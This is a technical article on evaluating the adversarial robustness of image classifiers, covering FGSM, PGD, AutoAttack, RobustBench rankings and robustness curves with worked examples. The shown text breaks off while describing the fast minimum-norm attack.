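# Limits of testing adversarial robustness at a single perturbation size: one-step and iterative attacks

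## Perturbation budgets, one-step attacks and iterative attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence, after someone adds a change too faint for a person to notice. Most of the research concerns images, though *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also lists malware detectors, spam filters and voice assistants as possible targets.

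Researchers usually report a model's adversarial robustness as a single percentage, its accuracy on a test set after an attack algorithm has altered every image by at most a fixed amount, the perturbation budget ε. Accuracy is usually lower when the algorithm takes many small steps than when it takes one, and in both cases it changes with ε. Researchers disagree about how to test models. Some fix one standard budget and use the strongest attack they can, some want accuracy at every budget, and some rely on single-step attacks, which need less computation. Much of the disagreement depends on how the attacks work.

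### The attacker and the budget

Robustness tests usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the complete model, including its weights. Real attackers often know less, but Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption on the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse is not always true. In the simplest version, the attacker succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label.

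A budget has meaning only together with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ2 norm is the change's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature.

Images typically store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many models take those numbers divided by 255. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value up or down by at most eight levels. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11, because colour values in a valid image can't be negative.

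The attacker may move all the values at once, and this is where the two norms come apart. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures that much of this research uses, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so 3,072 values per image. Shifting every one of them by 8/255 produces a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.031 and ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, some 55 times larger. In general, for $d$ features,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

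as Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, point out. At the same numerical ε, then, an ℓ∞ attacker can do everything an ℓ2 attacker can and usually a great deal more.

The threat set collects everything the attacker may submit in place of a clean input $x$:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\ \ x' \in [0,1]^d \,\}.$$

Within it the attacker looks for the input on which the model does worst:

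$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which training reduces. The attacker uses the loss because it has a slope to follow, while a count of errors jumps from 0 to 1 and has none. The loss is an imperfect substitute for the error count because, with more than two classes, a high loss and a wrong label usually go together but don't have to.

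Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the inner maximisation problem because it sits inside a second problem, which is to choose $\theta$ so that the worst loss inside the threat set is small on average. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attack has perturbed, is the practical version. Solving the inner problem exactly takes too much computation for all but fairly small neural networks. FGSM and PGD, the two attacks that matter most here, both solve it approximately.

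### One step

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier work had already found adversarial examples with a slow optimisation procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to show that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and the attack is what one gets by treating the loss as exactly linear:

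$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature grows. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates, moving every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest edge of that range. The attack requires one gradient computation.

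A model with three features is small enough to attack by hand. Let its score be

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1,$$

with a positive score meaning class A, and take an input $x = (0.50,\ 0.20,\ 0.90)$ that belongs to class A. The score is 0.25, so the model is right. With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ the gradient comes to about (−0.88, 0.44, −0.22), and its signs are (−, +, −). At ε = 0.1 FGSM produces (0.40, 0.30, 0.80). The new score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.10, and the model now answers class B.

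The score fell by 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5). No other change within the budget could have lowered it further. To see why, write the effect of a change δ on any linear score as $w \cdot \delta$. Then

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 ,$$

and the choice $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ turns both inequalities into equalities. So the maximum of $w \cdot \delta$ under an ℓ∞ budget is ε times the ℓ1 norm of $w$, and FGSM reaches it in one step (with the signs reversed when the attacker wants the score to fall). Clipping to the valid range does no harm to the argument, because each feature has its own separate interval and still goes as far as it can.

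Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that if a linear model has $n$ features and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. With 3,072 features, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.96. They tested logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s, and the error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Because FGSM is exact for this model, no other attack at the same ε could have produced a higher error rate.

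The one-step attack is exact for linear models with two classes. With ten classes there are ten weight vectors, and in general no single perturbation aligns with all of them.

### Where one step overshoots

In a neural network the gradient at $x$ describes the loss near $x$, and ε may reach well beyond the region where that description holds. A one-feature example is enough. Suppose the correct class's score, as a function of the change δ, is

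$$s(\delta) = 0.5 - 40\,\delta + 500\,\delta^2,$$

and the model errs when $s$ is negative. The budget is ε = 0.1. At δ = 0 the score is falling as δ grows, so the loss is rising, and FGSM jumps to δ = 0.1. There the score is 0.5 − 4 + 5 = 1.5. The attack has made the model more confident in the right answer than it was at the start.

An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 recomputes the gradient after each step. The first step brings the score to 0.15 and the second to −0.10, which is an error. Every δ between roughly 0.016 and 0.064 fools this model, but FGSM's single step went past the whole interval.

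In the same example, FGSM lands inside the interval and succeeds at ε = 0.03 but fails at ε = 0.1, even though the larger threat set contains the smaller one. True robustness cannot improve as the budget grows, so a rise in measured accuracy with ε is a sign of a flaw in the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for such a rise.

### Many steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, made the obvious repair and repeated the step at a smaller size. Their basic iterative method starts at $x_0 = x$ and applies

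$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

The step size α is how far each feature moves per step, and $T$ is the number of steps. The projection Π moves any point outside the threat set to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its clean value and to the valid range. Under ℓ2, the attack scales any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε, and it usually steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along the gradient's signs.

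The projection has to be centred on the clean input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) prints the rule with the projection centred on the current point $x_t$. As printed, the projection would have no effect when α is smaller than ε, and the attack could drift αT from the original image.

Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0–255 scale with α = 1 and set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten steps for ε = 8. They chose this by rule of thumb, so that the attack could reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. An attack that starts from the clean image can reach the edge only if αT is at least ε. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and accuracy then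 stayed roughly level up to ε = 32. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget below 48. One would expect a plateau like FGSM's if many images resembled the toy example, with larger steps causing some new errors and overshooting others, but the experiment does not establish that cause.

Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) standard in 2017. The attack is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. PGD uses the same update rule as the method above, but starts at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball around $x$ instead of at $x$ itself. Carlini and colleagues regard the two methods as nearly identical apart from this, and some authors also use the name PGD for runs that start at the clean input.

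On the three-feature model, the iterative attack starts from the clean input with α = 0.04. Its first two steps lead to (0.46, 0.24, 0.86) and (0.42, 0.28, 0.82), with scores of 0.11 and −0.03. The third step would reach (0.38, 0.32, 0.78), which is outside the budget, so the projection brings it back to (0.40, 0.30, 0.80), the same point FGSM found in one step. On a linear model, the extra steps do not strengthen the attack. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives a measured example on logistic regression, where FGSM and PGD produced the same AUC (a measure of how well scores separate two classes) to four decimal places.

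The random start matters when the loss has more than one peak. Suppose an image is misclassified when a score falls below zero, and the score dips slightly to the right of $x$, staying above zero, but dips far below zero to the left. If the score slopes down to the right at $x$, every run from $x$ ends in the shallow dip, while a run that starts on the left finds the error. A restart is another run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. For an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one start and 90.4% against 40 steps from each of 20 starts.

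Step size, iterations and restarts are thus settings of the search, and none of them changes the threat set. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. At a fixed budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, a range of more than ten points from changing only the attack.

### What a failed attack proves

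The robust accuracy of a model at budget ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly at every point of the threat set. An attack tries only a few of those points. Anyone can verify an error it finds by running the altered image through the model and checking that the change lies within the budget, but an attack that finds no error may have missed one at a point it did not try. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack yields a tighter bound, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

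The three attacked figures in the CIFAR-10 example are all valid upper bounds, so they do not conflict. The most informative is 45.8%. Counting an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack can sometimes tighten the bound further.

The notation in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the dependence explicit. For a classifier $C$ and an attack $\mathcal{A}$ with budget ε under the ℓp norm, the measured accuracy is

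$$\mathrm{Acc}(C, \mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon,p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon,p}(x_i)) = y_i\,\big].$$

The formula includes the attack as well as the classifier, so a high value can come from a strong model or from a weak search for adversarial inputs, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Adversarial Frontiers* even about AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks used in the field's best-known ranking. A search can fail because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients become useless to the attack although adversarial inputs still exist.

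To check how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on individual images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they inferred that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. They also said that their search could not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss.

A certificate approaches the truth from the other side. A verifier is a program that computes bounds on the model's outputs over the entire threat set at once. If the correct class stays ahead throughout, the model is provably robust on that input. If the bounds are too loose or time runs out, the input stays undecided and does not count. Hence

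$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small or very large. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both measures for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The network they trained to be easy to verify had a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy of 36.69% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The other network, which had ordinary adversarial training, scored higher under attack, at 41.99%. However, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the paper lists the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. The second network may well be more robust, but the only evidence for that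 is that the attacks failed more often.

On networks small enough for exact verification, one can measure how much PGD misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded each network as a set of linear constraints with an on/off variable for every unit whose state was uncertain, and let a solver settle every test image. For four MNIST networks of one architecture, each with its own training budget, the results convert to these accuracies:

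| Budget ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD was nearly exact at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 it missed adversarial inputs for almost one test image in ten. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial input lay close to the edge of the budget, so that only a small part of the threat set contained errors. The networks were small and the attack was an early version, and better searches would presumably close some of the gap. Still, these results give a reason to doubt that an attack adequate at one budget is adequate at another.

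### The robustness curve

Every figure so far belongs to one value of ε. To describe all values together, let $\delta^\star(x_i)$ be the smallest change that makes the model misclassify input $x_i$, with size zero if the model already gets it wrong. The robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|\delta^\star(x_i)\| > \varepsilon\,\big],$$

the share of inputs whose nearest adversarial version lies further away than ε. This is the form that Scionis and colleagues use. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the name in 2019, plotted the error instead, so their curves rise where these fall. At ε = 0 the curve gives ordinary clean accuracy, and from there it can only stay level or drop. The usual single-budget result is one point on it.

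For a linear model, Göpfert and colleagues give the ℓ∞ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary in closed form as $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_1$, where $b$ is the constant term. The ℓ2 distance has the same numerator over $\|w\|_2$. The three-feature input is 0.25/3.5 ≈ 0.071 from the boundary in ℓ∞ and about 0.109 in ℓ2, so it drops out of the ℓ∞ curve at ε ≈ 0.071. Because the two distances differ by the same factor for every input, a linear model's ℓ2 curve is its ℓ∞ curve stretched horizontally. This does not hold for models with curved boundaries, whose two curves can have quite different shapes.

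Finding $\delta^\star$ for a neural network requires a search, either with a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, or by running PGD at many budgets. Any successful change the search finds is at least as large as the smallest one, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every ε, and the gap between them may vary with ε.

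## The case for one standard budget and a strong attack

Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a tester with limited computing time must choose between trying more values of ε and searching harder at one of them. The case for searching harder rests largely on two papers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack.

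People who publish a defence claim that it works against a particular threat set. If they trained a network against perturbations of up to 8/255, the fair test is the worst input within 8/255, and measuring accuracy at 16/255 tests a claim they never made. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested defences under threat models they were not trained for and used excessively large perturbations. Large perturbations are a problem because ε is supposed to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. If a perturbation is large enough to turn one object into another, the model may be right to change its answer.

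A shared ε also makes papers comparable. Croce and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and readers can't tell whether 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 is better or worse than 50% at 8/255 unless one of the models is retested at the other's ε. RobustBench even marks entries that used 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

Published figures can also be wrong because the attack was too weak. Changing only the attack moved the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network discussed above by more than ten points at a fixed ε. Running the weaker attack at twenty budgets would have produced twenty loose bounds. It is hard to dispute that if the error comes from the search, the remedy is a better search.

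### Where ordinary PGD goes wrong

Croce and Hein start with the fixed step size, α. In the one-feature model from earlier, whether the attack finds an error depends on α. Steps of 0.01 found one in two moves. With α = 0.0001, a run of 100 steps only reaches δ = 0.01, where the score is still 0.15. With α = 0.2, the attack jumps to the edge of the budget at 0.1, then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 for as long as it runs, so it never lands between 0.016 and 0.064, where the errors are.

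Ordinary PGD also doesn't adjust its step size to the number of iterations. Its fifth step is the same size in a run of 10 as in a run of 1,000. Nor does it adapt when the loss stops rising. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those small steps didn't give better results in the end. A large iteration count in a paper is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack.

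### Auto-PGD

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with α = 2ε. The threat set is at most 2ε wide in each feature, so a single step can cross it. After an ordinary first step, each update combines a new gradient step with part of the previous move:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big),$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

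The last term is the momentum, which shortens a new step when it reverses the attack's previous direction. This helps while the steps are still very large.

At certain checkpoints the attack may halve α, depending on its progress. The first checkpoint comes 22% of the way through the run. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 iterations therefore has checkpoints after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shorten so that the attack can first explore the threat set and then settle on the best region it has found.

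Auto-PGD halves its step size α at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, that means 16 or fewer of 22 steps. It also halves α if it left α unchanged at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, which happens when the attack is cycling. After each halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

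On the one-feature model, momentum happens to be enough for the attack to find an error. The first three moves take δ to 0.1, −0.025 and 0.0375, and the model errs at the third. Without momentum, the attack would also find an error after halving its step size twice. It would return to δ = 0, its best point so far, and a step of 0.05 from there would reach a point where the model errs.

In Auto-PGD, the user sets only the number of iterations, $T$. Croce and Hein compared it with momentum PGD at seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε on four adversarially trained networks. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss at every iteration count from 25 to 1,000. In a wider test on 43 networks with cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 networks. The exceptions were mostly networks with gradient masking, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

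### The loss function

A better step size can't help when the gradient is zero. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. With limited numerical precision, the computer may round them to exactly zero, and the attack then stops changing the input.

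Suppose four classes have logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The second class has a probability of about 0.12, which leaves a usable gradient. Now multiply every logit by 100. Every prediction stays the same, but the second class's probability falls to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero as well, so PGD on that loss can't change the input, even though the model is no more robust than before.

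Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose measured robustness depended heavily on the attack's loss function. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. Auto-PGD reduced this to only 79.67% with cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with a different loss. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective against the network.

The new loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

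$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 it equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it is −200/400, which is again −0.5, and adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either. If an attack moves the logits to 4.2, 3.8, 1 and 0, the loss rises to −0.125. At 3.7, 4.1, 1.1 and 0 the second class has overtaken the correct one, and the loss is about +0.13. A positive value always means an error.

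AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class $t$ above the correct class:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

With the original denominator, this loss would stay at −1 while the correct class ranked first and the target third, so the attack would again have no gradient to follow.

The loss seems to matter more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the fixed-step variant that was most often the strongest left an average accuracy of 54.84% over the 43 networks, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

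### AutoAttack and the defences it re-tested

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first is Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, and the second is Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss with nine target classes. The third, FAB, is a gradient-based minimum-norm attack, also with nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

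Combining the four attacks guards against the failure of any one of them. Croce and Hein measured how much higher a model's accuracy was under each attack than under the best attack on that model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack was still the strongest of the four on nearly all the MNIST networks.

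In 2020 Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero, and one CIFAR-10 defence from 66.9% to 26.93%. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, so the differences don't all come from the attack, but using a partial test set can hardly explain gaps this large. The exception was a network that scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its original evaluation, which had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

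Adversarial training held up much better. The accuracy under attack of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several newer defences with higher reported accuracy turned out to be weaker. All of these corrections came from better attacks at the same ε. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

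### RobustBench

RobustBench turned the procedure into a standing leaderboard. It fixes the budget at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the submitters' results. They accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence.

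AutoAttack can fail even within these limits. It reduced one defence's accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop, which the gradient attacks had missed. Thirty restarts of Square Attack then reduced accuracy to 7.40%. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do, and the software now warns the user whenever it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the others. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved at the same ε.

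That column determines first place. These were the leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 on RobustBench in April 2026. All are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after training.

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The first network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
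| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add 1.57 points to the top network. A version of Auto-PGD adapted to the operator removed that gain and left the modified network 0.61 points below the original. The same thing happened when the developers added MeanSparse to the fourth network. The modified network scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the adapted attack, which puts it seventh. The leaderboard does not flag either result as potentially unreliable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, sorts the same models by raw AutoAttack accuracy and therefore names the MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, as the most robust. Even with one dataset, one norm and one ε, which model leads depends on which attack is used to rank the models.

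Supporters of the standard see this as the system working as intended, since someone found a better attack and the figure came down. That is reasonable, but the correction depended on someone making the effort to attack that particular model.

### Which parts of AutoAttack do the work

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each component adds. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against three adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and a fourth whose defence relies on gradient masking. The table gives their ℓ∞ results at 8/255 for one of the adversarially trained networks, a WideResNet-28-10, and for the gradient-masked network. Success is the share of images for which the attacks found an adversarial example, and a query is one forward or backward pass through the model.

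| Attacks run so far | Success, WideResNet-28-10 | Queries per image | Total time | Success, masked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 s | 64.3% |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 s | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 s | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 86.5% |

On the WideResNet, the last two attacks took more than three quarters of the time and found nothing new. The results were nearly the same on the other two adversarially trained networks, with FAB adding at most one image in a thousand. Random starting points changed the results by about 0.1 points or less, and not always in the same direction.

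These figures show how much each attack adds when run in this order, not how strong it is alone. FAB runs only on images that survived both versions of Auto-PGD. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB on its own came within a point of the full ensemble on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. It is mostly redundant here because it succeeds on the same images as Auto-PGD.

Melis and colleagues conclude that the full ensemble isn't worth the computation for models without gradient masking. But a tester often doesn't know in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients. Square Attack fooled the masked network on another 11% of images, and RobustBench's warning can't work without it. Testers could sensibly save computation by dropping FAB and keeping Square Attack, perhaps running it first on a sample of the images that withstand the other attacks. The study covered only four networks, though,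 so changing the standard for everyone would be premature.

Some researchers have already changed the standard evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as ineffective and tests on a fixed quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's for the same models, which is more than the 0.38-point gap between the fourth and fifth entries above. Small savings in computation like these can greatly reduce the comparability that the standard exists to provide.

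### What the standard leaves unmeasured

Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, developers can, intentionally or not, produce a defence that defeats it in particular. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks from outside for this reason. The leaderboard's entry rules exclude randomised defences, so it can't be used to compare them.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images. RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to it, but not the accuracy of a comparable undefended network. Bunzel makes this comparison for the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Their mean clean accuracy is 87.49%, which is 12 points below the best undefended classifier and 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

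The test also doesn't cover other kinds of threats. An attacker with a printed sticker, for example, can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255 and leave the rest unchanged. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

The most important omission here is how accuracy changes with ε. An accuracy of 73.71% under attack at 8/255 is also an upper bound on accuracy at every larger budget, but it doesn't show whether the images still classified correctly at 8/255 would be misclassified at 9/255 or remain correct up to 16/255. Some developers care about that difference. MMA training, a defence on the leaderboard, tries to push the decision boundary as far as possible from each image instead of to one common distance. It ranks 84th, with 41.44%. That result is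 fair for the claim that RobustBench tests, but MMA training was designed for a different goal, and defences may rank differently at other budgets.

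## The case for measuring accuracy at every budget

Göpfert and colleagues proposed robustness curves because earlier theorists had drawn general conclusions from one unfavourable value of ε. In one of their examples, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, and each of many weak features equals η times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy $p$ and keeps it at every ℓ∞ budget below 1. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more accurate on clean inputs, but the earlier theorists considered it fragile because its accuracy collapses at ε = 2η.

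Take $p = 0.9$, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features. The average of these features is normally distributed, with mean 0.03 times the label and standard deviation 0.01. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the average by up to ε, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy is Φ((0.03 − ε)/0.01), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That gives 99.9% at ε = 0, 97.7% at 0.01, 50% at 0.03 and 0.1% at 0.06. The averaging classifier is fragile at 0.06, but below about 0.017 it is the more robust of the two. A test at a single ε could therefore favor either classifier, depending on the ε chosen.

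Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which measures whether a model's answer changes within ε, regardless of whether the original answer was correct. This helps distinguish a fragile model from one that is merely inaccurate.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Evaluators can do this and still judge a defence only within the budget its developers claimed. The rest of the curve mostly tests the attack, because a large enough perturbation must succeed.

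### Computing a curve

The simplest method is to run PGD separately at each budget on a grid, such as 1/255, 2/255 and so on. An adversarial input that PGD finds at 4/255 is also allowed at every larger budget, so the tester can skip that image in the later runs. This saves computation, but the tester then can't see whether the attack's measured accuracy rises with ε, which would be a sign that the attack is flawed.

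A binary search looks for each image's own threshold instead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, does this for every fixed-budget attack. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it keeps testing the midpoint. If an attack can fool the model on some image only from 5.3/255 upwards, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, in units of 1/255, and the last of these works. The ten runs share 2,000 queries, which leaves each about 100 gradient steps.

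The search assumes that an attack which works at one budget also works at every larger one. This is false for FGSM in the earlier example, where it overshoots. A search that started at ε = 0.1 would find no error, double to 0.2, find none there either, and never test the budgets between 0.016 and 0.064 where the errors occur.

A minimum-norm attack adjusts the budget while it searches, so it doesn't need a separate run for each budget. It returns one distance per image, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

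### The fast minimum-norm attack

Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, built such an attack from PGD. It lowers the correct class's lead over the best other class,

$$L = z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j ,$$

which is negative when the model is wrong. The attack starts at the clean image with δ = 0 and ε = 0. At each iteration it computes the gradient of $L$ and then sets a new budget:

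$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + L/\|\nabla L\|_q & \text{if it has found no error yet,}\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{if it found one earlier but the model is now right,}\\[2pt] \min\big(\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\ \|\hat\delta\|_p\big) & \text{if the model is now wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the smallest successful perturbation found so far, and $\ell_q$ is the dual norm of $\ell_p$ ($\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$). The first case estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the model as linear.

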